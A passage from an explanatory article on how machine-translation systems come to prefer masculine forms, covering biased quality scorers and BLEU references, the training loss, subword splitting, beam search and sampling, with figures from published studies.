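To test scoring models for gender bias, researchers take a source that leaves gender open and score two translations that differ only in gender, such as "el profesor" and "la profesora" for "the professor". Both are correct, so they should get the same score. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 models this way on translations from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Most models scored the masculine version significantly higher in most languages. Most also scored gender-neutral wordings below gendered ones.

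*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two of the same models and three newer ones. The table shows the feminine score divided by the masculine score for four of the five models.

| Scoring model | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
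| MetricX 24 XL | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.974 |

Every ratio is below 1. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because the Spanish, French and Italian sentences came from one test set and the sentences in the other languages came from a different one.

A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee a good scorer. In the tests by Zaranis and colleagues, the language model Mistral 7B had an average ratio of 0.996. But when the English stated the person's gender, it failed to score the correct form higher in 74% of cases, largely because it often gave both forms the same score. Models that could distinguish the forms tended to make more mistakes about women. xCOMET XL, for example, failed 1.8 times as often when the source referred to a woman as when it referred to a man.

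### How a small gap affects the training data

When many translations score close to a filter's threshold, a gap of one or two per cent between masculine and feminine quality scores can make the filter drop many more feminine translations. Zaranis and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations in their test set and only 63% of the feminine ones.

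If a collection began with equal numbers of both forms, that filter would leave it 54% masculine. Applied to the Spanish shares that Ondoño-Soler and Forcada found, the same rates would reduce the feminine share for "nurse" from 63% to 59%, and for "teacher" from 11% to 9%. This is only an illustration, since a real crawl contains many bad translations that would fail the filter whatever their gender. But it shows that such a filter would add modestly to an already large imbalance. The filter would lower the feminine share for nurses as well as for other occupations, which strengthens a masculine default but not the stereotype that nurses are women. It would strengthen stereotypes only if its scores treated occupations differently.

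Quality scores add gender bias, according to *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *GAMBIT+* started with English texts that mention an occupation without revealing the person's gender, and added Turkish and Finnish versions. A language model then produced masculine and feminine translations in 11 languages with grammatical gender, which gave 33 language pairs with 8,771 texts each. Ten scoring models rated the translations, though one rated only those from English.

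The models' scores favoured the masculine most for occupations such as ships' engineers, plumbers and blasters. For the ten occupations at that end of the list, every model scored the masculine higher, and the average gap was between 15% and 18% of each model's range of scores. At the other end were fashion models, child care workers and midwives, for which the average favoured the feminine by 7% at most. Even for the most feminine-leaning occupation, three of the ten models scored the masculine higher. A filter that used these scores would probably remove sentences about female engineers more often than sentences about male midwives, but Filandrianos and colleagues did not test this by filtering a collection.

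The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size. For one model, the average difference between the two versions was 104% of the model's score range, which is impossible if the range covers all the individual scores. The same model could also explain much of why gaps were larger with English sources than with Turkish or Finnish ones, because it had the largest gap and scored only the English-source pairs.

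Quality scores are also used after training, to pick the best of several candidate translations. Zaranis and colleagues had a translation model generate 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence in six languages. Without a scorer, masculine forms led feminine ones by 45.7 on their measure. Choosing with CometKiwi 22 widened the lead to 46.8, while choosing with CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to 43.5. The narrowing is surprising because the XXL model had the stronger masculine preference of the two when it compared matched pairs. But the candidates differ in many ways besides gender, and the scorer may pick a feminine one for its better wording. A scorer's preference on matched pairs therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect when it chooses between real outputs.

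Jang and colleagues tried to correct the scores themselves. Their system, FairQE, uses a language model to find words whose gender is ambiguous and to write the missing versions. A conventional scorer rates all the versions, and the difference between the highest and lowest scores is the measure of bias, b. For ambiguous sentences, FairQE then gives a second score, from the language model, a weight of 5b / (1 + 5b). If the versions scored 0.84 and 0.80, b would be 0.04 and the second score would count for about 17% of the total. With CometKiwi 22 as the conventional scorer, the average ratio across six languages rose from 0.985 to 0.994. Agreement with human ratings of English–German translations also improved. No one has tested whether a collection filtered this way would keep more feminine examples.

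### When the only reference is masculine

An older kind of score compares a translation with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence. The best known, BLEU, counts how many of the translation's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the reference. Suppose the source is "The doctor is tired" and the reference is "El doctor está cansado". An identical translation matches completely. "La doctora está cansada" is just as correct, but its only match is the word "está".

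BLEU penalizes a masculine output scored against a feminine reference as much as a feminine output scored against a masculine one. Its scores favor masculine output overall when the references contain more masculine words than feminine ones, as they often do, including on the Spanish side of FLORES.

Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, measured the effect with English sentences such as "I have friends who are orphans", for which they had both masculine and feminine references. NLLB's translations scored 40.1 against the masculine references and 28.7 against the feminine ones. Because the translations were identical, the difference of more than 11 points comes from the choice of reference and reflects how often NLLB chose the masculine. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) reports a similar drop, of more than 8 points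 on average, with a related score.

Developers commonly use BLEU to decide which version of a system to keep. With mostly masculine references, a version that defaulted to the masculine would tend to beat an equally good one that used both forms. This follows from how BLEU is calculated, but these experiments did not test how much it has influenced the systems that developers released. Accepting either reference removes the penalty for a feminine translation, but it also hides the imbalance, because a system that never produced a feminine form could match the 40.4 that NLLB scored this way.

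## How does training turn past translations into a preference?

A translation model starts with nearly random probabilities. Training software feeds it source sentences from the collection and checks how much probability the model gives to each word of the paired translation. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to make those words slightly more probable. After many millions of these adjustments, the model's probabilities reflect the imbalance in the examples.

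### The training objective

Training tries to minimise a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, give the usual formula for a source sentence x and a translation with the words t₁ to tₙ:

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x)

Here p is the model's probability for each word, given x and the earlier words. The loss uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. A word given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6 nats. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the sum of the losses over all examples.

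The earlier words in the formula come from the existing translation, not from the model's own output. In "La doctora está cansada", the article indicates the gender of the words after it, so most of the training loss caused by the unspecified gender comes from predicting "la".

Suppose that "the doctor" begins 100 otherwise identical English sentences, and that 85 of the Spanish translations begin with "el" and 15 with "la". The model receives the same input each time, so it has to give "el" the same probability p each time. If "la" gets the rest, the average loss on that word is

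L(p) = −0.85 ln p − 0.15 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest where its slope, −0.85/p + 0.15/(1 − p), is zero. That happens at p = 0.85, where the loss is 0.85 × 0.163 + 0.15 × 1.897, or about 0.42 nats.

| Probability of "el" | Loss when the translation has "el" | Loss when it has "la" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.49 |
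| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.70 |

The model reaches this point through many small adjustments. Each example pushes the model towards the form it contains, in proportion to the probability the model gave the other form. At p = 0.85, the 85 masculine examples each push with a strength of 0.15, and the 15 feminine ones with 0.85. Both totals are 12.75, so the pushes cancel out. If p is lower, the masculine examples push harder overall, and if it is higher, the feminine ones do.

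A 2019 blog post, Machine Translation Weekly's *Gender and Machine Translation*, explains that a system without wider context has to guess, and that "the safest guess is always the most frequent option". This is true of a system that must commit to one answer, but the training loss penalises near-certainty. A model that gave "el" a probability of 0.99 would do slightly worse than one that gave each form 0.5. Training alone would leave the masculine form at 85%, but decoding can turn this into 100% of the output.

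### What one reference conceals

Each of the 100 examples gives only one form as the answer, so a pair with "el doctor" doesn't show that "la doctora" would have been equally valid. Raising the probability of "el" lowers the probability of every other word, and the most probable alternatives lose the most. A correct alternative like "la" therefore loses more probability than an absurd word, whose probability was already close to zero.

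Ott and colleagues describe this as a general feature of translation. A sentence usually has several good translations, but the training data typically contains only one. They attribute the range of possible translations partly to source sentences that don't specify gender, tense or number.

The 85 and 15 could come from translators who knew each doctor's gender, or from translators who didn't and mostly used the generic masculine. Each sentence had one correct translation in the first case and at least two in the second, but the loss is the same, and so is the probability that minimises it. A model trained this way can't distinguish cases where either form is correct from cases where the correct form is usually masculine for reasons missing from the data. If each source sentence came with both translations, "el" and "la" would appear 100 times each and the best value of p would be 0.5.

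The model keeps the feminine form only as a less probable output, which doesn't show that it is a correct alternative, because mistakes in the data also get low probabilities. Ott and colleagues found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" in two widely used training sets were mostly copies of the source sentence. The loss doesn't distinguish a feminine form that translators used 1% of the time from an error that occurs 1% of the time.

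Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* that an unbiased model should be confident about gender when the source states it and give both forms equal probability when the source is ambiguous. In the doctor example, equal probabilities would raise the loss from 0.42 to 0.69 nats, so training would move the model away from them.

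Researchers tested whether existing models' translations vary more when the gender is left open, as an unbiased model's should. They used WinoMT sentences with "he" or "she", and versions with "they", which leave the gender open. For each sentence they sampled 128 translations, picking words at random according to their probabilities, and calculated how much the translations varied. Translations from the Spanish model in OPUS-MT, a family of freely available systems, varied less when the gender was open (1.12, against 1.23 when it was stated), and so did those from the French model (1.43 against 1.79). Translations from the Ukrainian and Russian models varied more, although these models translated less well overall. The measure also picks up differences in wording unrelated to gender, so the results for single sentences are easier to interpret.

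One such sentence was "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair." The OPUS-MT models produced only masculine nouns for the mechanic in all four languages. If the feminine had a probability of 15%, the chance of drawing 128 translations without it would be less than one in a billion. Its probability must therefore have been much lower than 15%, but the experiment can't show how low, because the sampling method discards words whose probability is below a small threshold.

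### How closely do probabilities follow the counts?

The doctor example assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. Ott and colleagues tested something close to this assumption with words unrelated to gender. They picked ten words from the target side of a training set that each occurred between 3,000 and 7,000 times. They replaced every occurrence of each word with one of two substitutes, chosen at random in a fixed proportion, and trained a new model on the altered text. The source sentences gave no clue about which substitute to expect, just as "the doctor" gives no clue about gender. When they sampled translations from the model, the substitutes appeared in nearly the same proportion as in the data, whatever that proportion was.

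One source sentence, about a president cutting off a speaker, had 798 translations, 36 of them distinct. The model's probabilities matched the frequencies of these versions fairly well. The match was poorer for extremely rare words and for whole sentences, where the model spread its probability over too many possible translations.

These results strongly support the step from counts to probabilities for common words. But the substitutes were arbitrary, whereas the choice between "el" and "la" also depends on everything else the model has learned about doctors and Spanish. There is little direct evidence about gendered words, partly because the developers of most recent systems don't release their training data.

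*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) examined older speech translation models trained only on MuST-C, a public collection of TED talks. The study looked at words that speakers use about themselves, such as "become" in "I have become a student", which in Italian is "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. For each word, it compared the share of masculine forms in the training data with the model's preference. The masculine share averaged between 68% and 72%, depending on the language and the model.

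To isolate what the models had learned about the target language, Conti and colleagues replaced the information from the audio with zeros. A multilingual model then gave masculine forms 74% to 81% of the probability, more than their share of the data. Separate models for each language gave them 63% to 64%, less than their share. The preference therefore roughly matched the proportion of masculine forms in the data but did not reproduce it exactly. These figures are approximate because the models never received zeros as input in training.

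The gender the models chose for a word was only weakly connected to how often each form appeared in the training data. The masculine was the more common form for 394 of the 440 words, so almost any feminine output would be the rarer form. This was true of 173 of the multilingual model's 197 feminine outputs in Spanish. The few words that were more common in the feminine allow a better comparison. They made up 12% of the feminine outputs and 9% of the masculine ones in Spanish, 14% and 8% in French, and 8% and 6% in Italian. These gaps would be much larger if the counts for each word had determined the choice. Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learned that masculine forms are generally more common, not a separate rate for each word.

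That conclusion would explain a masculine default better than it would explain an occupational stereotype. But these models also received the speaker's voice, and the multilingual one used the correct form for women 77% to 81% of the time. A strong clue in the voice could hide an effect that word counts would have in written text. The words also included everyday verbs and adjectives such as "grown up", which carry weaker gender stereotypes than "nurse" or "engineer".

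For text, Eluz and colleagues found a significant correlation between how often a gendered occupation word appeared in training data and how accurately a system used it, in German, Spanish and Hebrew. Their test sentences stated the person's gender, so the result doesn't show which form a system chooses when either is correct. None of these studies changed the masculine share for an occupation and then measured the probability a model gave each form when the source left the gender open. The 85% in the doctor example is therefore a prediction from the formula, supported by an experiment on other words.

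### How a preference reaches rare words

Many occupations appear too seldom in training data for counts of their masculine and feminine translations to be meaningful. A system can still prefer one gender for them because it converts every word into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. Words that occur in similar sentences and need similar translations tend to get similar vectors, so a preference learned from common occupations can carry over to rare ones.

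Suppose "anaesthetist" appears only three times in the training examples, while "surgeon" appears thousands of times, usually with a masculine translation. If the two words have similar vectors, the calculation that favours "el" for "surgeon" will also tend to favour it for "anaesthetist". Training has no separate rule for which features of "surgeon" should carry over. The same mechanism also carries over features that help the model translate rare words well, such as the fact that an anaesthetist is a person who works in a hospital.

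In *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020) measured gender associations in English word vectors built from two English–Spanish collections. One was Europarl, with about 2 million sentence pairs. The other had 54,000 pairs from Wikipedia, half from biographies of women and half from biographies of men. They built the vectors with Word2Vec, a program that derives each word's vector from the words that appear near it.

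To find a gender direction g among the vectors, they took the differences between eight pairs of words such as "he" and "she", and identified what these differences had in common. They then calculated how closely a set N of occupation words lined up with that direction:

direct bias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|

The cosine is 0 when an occupation's vector w is unrelated to the gender direction and 1 or −1 when w lies entirely along that direction. The average for about 140 occupations was 0.23 in Europarl and 0.10 in the biographies. The formula ignores the cosine's sign, so the average measures how strongly occupations are associated with gender but not which gender.

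Another of their tests is closer to the case of the anaesthetist. They trained a classifier on the vectors of 255 words that earlier research had labelled as stereotypically masculine or feminine, then used it to classify 1,022 others. It was correct for 80.6% of the words with the Europarl vectors and 73.3% with the biography vectors, compared with about 50% for guessing. A pattern learned from some words can therefore predict the stereotype attached to others.

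Costa-jussà and de Jorge warn that the two sets of results are not comparable, so the lower figures may not be due to the balanced data. The biographies contain far less text and a smaller vocabulary, and the amount of repetition affects the vectors. Biographies balanced between women and men can still contain stereotypes, because the women and men may have had different occupations. These vectors also came from a separate program, so they show that the text contains the associations but not that a translation system uses them.

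### Words that trigger a gender

Other words in the sentence can also change the probability of a masculine or feminine translation. In an example from Vanmassenhove, a system translates "you are beautiful" into French as "tu es belle", with a feminine adjective, but "you are smart" as "tu es intelligent", with a masculine one. The post in Machine Translation Weekly describes a sentence in which Google Translate used the masculine form for a doctor, even though a pronoun identified her as a woman. It used the feminine form when the sentence called her pretty.

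Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, tested the effect of adjectives more systematically. They wrote sentences like "The clever assistant finished the work", combining 30 occupations with 15 adjectives. Earlier research on word vectors had linked five of the adjectives with women, five with men and five with neither. Two translation services and two large language models translated the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch. The analysis of adjectives left out Dutch, where most of the translations were neutral.

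Adjectives made almost no difference for occupations that are mostly male or evenly mixed in the United States. Whatever the adjective, the systems used the masculine 87% to 93% of the time. For mostly female occupations such as receptionist and housekeeper, masculine translations were less common with "pleasant" or "shy" than with no adjective. The apparent effect of "stable", the largest of any adjective, was probably an artefact, because the systems often translated the word in its horse-related sense and the researchers counted those translations as errors.

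An adjective could have the same effect on the odds of a feminine translation for two occupations but change the output for only one. Suppose "shy" doubles those odds. An occupation with a feminine probability of 5% would rise to about 10%, and one with 40% would rise to 57%. A system that returns only the more probable form would switch from the masculine to the feminine form for the second occupation but not the first.

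In *What Triggers my Model?*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025) looked for the words that influenced a model's choice of gender. They used contrastive explanations, which identify the parts of an input that led a model to one output instead of a particular alternative. They translated 60 natural English sentences that leave a person's gender open into German with OPUS-MT, and wrote a second version of each translation with the opposite gender, such as "die Beraterin" (a female adviser) for "der Berater". They then calculated how much each English word contributed to the model's preference at the first point where the two versions differed, in this case "der" or "die".

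One sentence was about a scotch maker trying to engage a consumer who might otherwise throw the bottle away. Apart from "consumer", the words that most influenced the consumer's gender in the translation were "scotch" (0.079 on a scale where all the contributions add up to 1), "maker" (0.075) and "engage" (0.052). None of these words indicates whether the consumer is a man or a woman.

The researchers compared the influential words with those that 20 people had marked as affecting their own impression of the person's gender, and found a noticeable overlap. But the 20 people often disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers also left the noun for the person, articles, punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker out of the comparison, although that marker was often among the most influential items.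 The words they compared may therefore explain only part of the model's choice.

*Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to a new collection of ambiguous English sentences and two target languages. It also found context words that influence the choice of gender. Contrastive explanations can show that "scotch" affected the German article, but not which training examples gave it that effect. To find that out, researchers would need to change training examples and retrain the model.

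### Why feminine forms can be harder to learn

Feminine forms are often rare, and a model has fewer chances to learn a rare word. Vanmassenhove describes a 2021 experiment in which models translated the same text they had been trained on. The masculine singular "président", the most common form of that French noun, became even more common in the output. The feminine plural "présidentes", the least common form, became rarer, and some models never produced it. Both training and decoding contributed to this result, but it shows that a form can disappear from a model's output even when the training text contains it.

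Rare words can also take a model more steps to produce. Most systems split words into pieces so that they can write any word with a limited vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pieces that occur together most often, so common words end up as one piece while rare words stay split into several. A masculine form may then need one prediction and its feminine counterpart two or three, and the model multiplies the probabilities of the pieces to get the probability of the word.

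Splitting a word into pieces doesn't have to make it less probable, since the later pieces can be nearly certain once the first is in place. Eluz and colleagues investigated whether it does in practice. In German, Spanish and Hebrew, feminine forms of occupations and forms that went against a stereotype tended to have more pieces. The difference between masculine and feminine was smaller in Spanish, where the feminine often changes only the last letter. Systems were also less accurate with forms that went against a stereotype when those forms had more pieces than their counterparts.

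But the system splits rare words into more pieces because they are rare. After accounting for frequency, the researchers found no significant relationship between the number of pieces and accuracy, though with only 45 to 67 word pairs per language, they could have missed a small effect. They also added the occupation words to the vocabulary so that the system no longer split them. This brought little improvement in German and made the measures of bias worse in Hebrew. Frequency in the training data appears to matter more than splitting.

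In *How to Split*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2021) found that the method of splitting words still makes a difference. They trained speech translation systems from English into French and Italian on the same data, changing only how the systems split the target words. Of about 2,000 pairs of gendered words in each language, the feminine form was rarer than the masculine in over 86%. It was also longer in almost 95% of the French pairs, but only 15% of the Italian ones.

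The table shows how often each system chose the correct form for words that speakers used about themselves.

| Method of splitting | French, women | French, men | Italian, women | Italian, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE (joins frequent sequences) | 37.2% | 75.4% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Single characters | 48.2% | 74.8% | 48.3% | 85.1% |
| DPE (a trained model chooses the pieces) | 49.1% | 70.3% | 44.8% | 81.6% |
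| Morfessor (looks for meaningful parts) | 42.7% | 75.1% | 36.6% | 81.0% |
| LMVR (a variant of Morfessor) | 32.9% | 77.0% | 39.6% | 89.0% |

When a word's gender depended on clues in the speaker's voice, which a text system doesn't have, every system was much more accurate for men, and none reached 50% for women. Dividing words into single characters instead of using BPE raised accuracy for women by 11 points in French and 15 in Italian, and lowered it for men by less than 4. Characters also raised accuracy for women by between 4 and 5 points when another word in the sentence stated that the person was a woman.

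Gaido and colleagues suggest that where a word is split matters more than how many pieces it is split into. The number of pieces did not explain these differences in French, where DPE added the most extra pieces to feminine forms and was the most accurate for women, while BPE added the fewest and was one of the two worst. BPE divided the French for "adopted" into "adop" and "té" for a man and "adop" and "tée" for a woman. DPE split off the feminine's final "e" as its own piece. The same "e" marks the feminine in thousands of other words, so a system could learn its meaning from all of them and apply it to "adoptée", which occurred only 30 times in the training data. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a manual check of 50 output sentences per system.

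Eluz and colleagues compared words split into more or fewer pieces by one method. They did not test whether a piece that marks only gender would help, so their result is compatible with such a benefit. Feminine forms could be hard to learn mainly because they are rare, and a well-placed split could still reduce that disadvantage by letting the model apply what it learns from common forms to rare ones.

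BPE had the best average BLEU score in French and came within 0.2 points of the best in Italian, while single characters scored lowest in both. Developers who choose a method by BLEU would therefore tend to pick one that is worse at feminine forms. To combine the advantages of BPE and single characters, Gaido and colleagues trained a system to produce both kinds of output from a shared analysis of the speech, and used only the BPE output as the translation. Accuracy for women speaking about themselves rose from 37.2% to 40.6% in French and from 33.2% to 52.2% in Italian. Average BLEU scores also rose slightly.

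## Why does the user see only one gendered form?

Suppose the model has learned the proportions in the example exactly, 85 masculine translations to 15 feminine, so it gives "el" a probability of 0.85 and "la" 0.15 at the start of its translation of "The doctor is tired". Decoding, the step that turns these probabilities into a sentence, must choose one word. Translation systems have traditionally looked for the most probable translation, so the user sees "el" every time, with no sign that the model also gave "la" some probability.

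As long as the two versions differ only in gender, the size of the majority doesn't affect the output. The more common form would appear every time, even if the examples had been split 55 to 45.

### From a majority to every translation

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed a measure of this effect, which they call bias amplification. For a given word or activity, they calculate the share of cases that belong to the more common gender, first in the training examples and then in the system's output:

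amplification = share in the output − share in the training examples

For the doctor, the amplification is 100% − 85%, or 15 percentage points. With a 55 to 45 split it is 45 points, so amplification is largest when the examples are most evenly split.

Choosing the majority form every time can still look like the best policy if a developer scores each output against a single human translation. If 85% of the doctors in those translations are masculine, a system that always chooses the masculine will match 85% of them. A system that chose each form in proportion to its probability would match only 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%.

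| Majority form in the examples | Share in the output | Amplification | Matches if the system always picks the majority | Matches if it picks in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% masculine | 100% | 5 points | 95% | 90.5% |
| 85% masculine | 100% | 15 points | 85% | 74.5% |
| 63% feminine | 100% | 37 points | 63% | 53.4% |
| 55% masculine | 100% | 45 points | 55% | 50.5% |

In the last row, the system gains 4.5 points of accuracy and loses every feminine translation.

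In the English–Spanish corpus that Ondoño-Soler and Forcada studied, "nurse" is feminine 63% of the time. If a model's probabilities followed that corpus and the sentence gave no other clue, "nurse" would always come out feminine. Of the 88 noun combinations in the study, 86 would always come out masculine, including "dancer", at 38% feminine, and "student", at 4%. Decoding would turn a moderate imbalance into a strict rule, for both the masculine default and the stereotype about nurses.

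Zhao and colleagues measured amplification in image labelling, not translation. Women were the cooks in about two thirds of the cooking pictures in the training set, but in 84% of the pictures the trained system labelled as cooking. The average amplification across activities was only 5 points. The effect is limited because a photograph usually contains evidence of who is cooking, whereas nothing in "The doctor is tired" indicates the doctor's gender or counteracts the majority gender in the training data.

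Measuring amplification in this sense requires the training examples, which most developers of current systems don't release. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) used labour statistics as the baseline for translations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. The systems over-represented men in some occupations, while their over-representation of women was close to zero. Such a gap could come from the training text, the model or decoding, so it doesn't measure what decoding adds.

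### How the article settles the rest

The simplest decoding method, greedy search, takes the most probable word at each step and never goes back. Beam search keeps several partial translations, extends each by a word, discards all but the most probable, and returns the best complete sentence. Beam search might seem to give "la" a better chance than greedy search, since it can keep more than one candidate for the first word.

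A beam search that keeps two partial translations of "The doctor is tired" might have "El" (0.85) and "La" (0.15) after the first word, so both genders are still available. Spanish has two common nouns for a doctor, "doctor" and "médico". The model might give "doctor" 60% and "médico" 40% after "El", and "doctora" 90% and "médica" 10% after "La".

| Partial translation | Calculation | Probability | Kept? |
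|---|---|---|---|
| El doctor | 0.85 × 0.6 | 0.510 | Yes |
| El médico | 0.85 × 0.4 | 0.340 | Yes |
| La doctora | 0.15 × 0.9 | 0.135 | No |
| La médica | 0.15 × 0.1 | 0.015 | No |

At the second word, the search keeps two masculine synonyms and drops the feminine form. Both candidates continue with "está", and the adjective has to agree with the noun, so "cansado" is now far more probable than "cansada". The system returns "El doctor está cansado". A wider beam would keep "La doctora" for longer, but each further choice of wording, such as "está cansado" or "se siente cansado", adds masculine candidates that compete with it.

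Synonyms can also work against the majority gender. With a 55 to 45 split and the same nouns, "La doctora" would score 0.45 × 0.9, or 0.405, and "El doctor" only 0.33. Greedy search would choose "El" as the first word, but beam search would return the feminine sentence, although the masculine is more probable overall. The rule that the majority always wins holds exactly only when both genders have the same choice of wordings.

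### Comparing search with sampling

Two studies in 2020 compared beam search with sampling to test how much decoding changes a model's output. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so if the model's probability for "la" is 15%, "la" should appear in about 15% of sampled translations.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) examines pronouns in translations from German to English. It compares a fully trained model that used sampling with a much weaker model that used beam search. Beam search raises BLEU a great deal, so the models were paired this way to make their quality equal by that measure. Both scored 16.2.

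They then calculated recall, the share of each pronoun's uses in the human translations that the system also produced. Recall was 0.35 for "she" and 0.33 for "her" with sampling, but 0.04 and 0.02 with beam search. Beam search had higher recall for masculine pronouns. It also replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced masculine pronouns with "she" or "her".

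The gap is large, but the models in the comparison differed in amount of training as well as in search method. To bring the beam-search model down to 16.2, Roberts and colleagues stopped its training after a single pass through a third of the training examples. A model trained so briefly has little opportunity to learn less frequent words, and "she" is less frequent than "he" in this data. Some of the missing pronouns may therefore be due to the short training rather than to beam search.

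The results for fully trained models are better evidence, because only the decoding changed. Roberts and colleagues varied the temperature (T), which controls how strongly sampling favours probable words. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the doctor's 85 to 15 split is unchanged. At T = 0.5, the masculine rises to 97%, and as T approaches 0 it approaches 100%, which is equivalent to greedy search.

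Lowering the temperature or switching to beam search shifted translations from German and French into English towards masculine pronouns, which were more common in the training data. Translations from English into German shifted towards "sie", which the study counted as feminine. But "sie" can mean "she", "they" or, with a capital letter, "you", so it is more common than "er" ("he"). The increase therefore doesn't mean that the translations mentioned more women. It shows that search makes the more frequent word even more common, whether that word is masculine or feminine.

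These pronoun tests differ slightly from the doctor example. A German sentence with "er" or "sie" often indicates the person's gender, so many of the lost pronouns were errors, not arbitrary choices between two correct forms. If search can suppress "she" even when the source supports it, it should have at least as much effect when the source doesn't indicate gender, but Roberts and colleagues did not test that.

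*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) examines more generally whether the known faults of neural translation come from the models or from the search for the most probable output. Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. On sentences held back from training, they compared samples from the models, beam-search output and human translations. The samples were usually close to the human translations in sentence length, word frequency and word order. The beam-search output differed more on nearly every measure and for nearly every language pair. They concluded that decoding is at least partly responsible for many faults that researchers had attributed to the models.

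Even the most probable translation may have a low probability. When Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples for each sentence in an English–German news test, the beam-search translation appeared among them for fewer than half of the sentences. Gender can vary much less than wording. If a model drew 1,000 Spanish translations of the sentence about the doctor, they might include hundreds of different wordings, yet about 850 might still begin with the masculine "el". A user who sees one translation can't tell that there were many other wordings, or that 15% of the samples made the doctor a woman.

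*Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) measured the combined effect of training and decoding on vocabulary, in the experiment where "présidentes" disappeared from some models' output. The 1,000 most frequent French words made up 79.8% of the training text and 82.0% of a neural system's translation of the same material. The share of words outside the top 2,000 fell from 13.6% to 11.8%. These shifts of about two percentage points across the whole vocabulary are much smaller than a jump from 85% to 100%, because the source sentence gives far more evidence for most words than for the gender of an unnamed doctor.

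### Is the other form among the discarded candidates?

Beam search produces a list of complete candidate translations, and the system normally shows the user only the first. If the feminine version were second or third, the system could easily retrieve it.

*First the Worst* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2021) lists the four best German candidate translations for each of five randomly chosen sentences from WinoMT, a test set in which a pronoun fixes one person's gender. Each sentence also mentions a second person whose gender the English leaves open. In four of the sentences, all the candidates gave this person the same gender. The assistant, editor and writer were always men, and the teacher was always a woman. Only the sentence about a broker and a client offered both genders, with a female client in one of the four candidates.

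The candidates differed mainly in wording. In the sentence about the editor, a labourer hands in a job application. The four versions alternate between "Antrag" and "Bewerbung" for the application and between "Job" and "Arbeit" for the job, but all four use the masculine "den Herausgeber" for the editor. In this real output, as in the doctor example, variations in wording crowd out the other gendered form.

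Five sentences can only illustrate the pattern, but Saunders and colleagues also tested it on all of WinoMT. They gave the software the correct gender of the person the pronoun refers to and had it pick a candidate translation that matched. The accuracy after this reranking roughly shows how often the list of candidates contained the correct form.

| Target language | Most probable of 4 | Best gender match among 4 | Best gender match among 20 | Best match among 20 gender variants |
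|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.1% | 66.5% | 74.3% | 84.2% |
| Spanish | 47.8% | 53.9% | 63.5% | 66.3% |
| Hebrew | 47.5% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 65.3% |

With four candidates, reranking gained only 4 to 7 points. With 20, it corrected about a third of the Spanish errors and just under a quarter of the Hebrew ones. For most of the remaining errors, the list presumably contained no candidate with the correct gender, though some may come from mistakes by the software that identified the gender of German, Spanish and Hebrew words.

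The last column comes from a second search that could change only gender. It started from the system's own first translation and allowed changes such as "el" to "la" and "médico" to "médica", so synonyms no longer took up space in the list. Many more correct forms then appeared, so the model could evidently produce them, and ordinary search had left them out in favour of synonyms. But when Saunders and colleagues took the most probable of these variants without reranking, accuracy barely changed (48.3% for Spanish, against 47.8% before), because the other gender, though now in the list, was still not ranked first.

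Even this search did not always produce a feminine form. The word for "editor" stayed masculine in all four gender variants, two of which contained the ungrammatical "die Job". Either the model assigned a lower probability to the feminine noun than to a grammatical mistake, or the software's list of permitted changes didn't include that noun.

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020) describes a more forceful method, which requires the search to include words of the correct gender. On WinoMT, this raised accuracy by 30.5 percentage points for German, to 91%, and by 28 points for French. Reranking and forced words both show that developers can change a system's gender choices through decoding alone, without retraining. But both methods require the correct gender as input, so they don't help when the source text doesn't specify a doctor's gender.

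### When the model itself is almost certain

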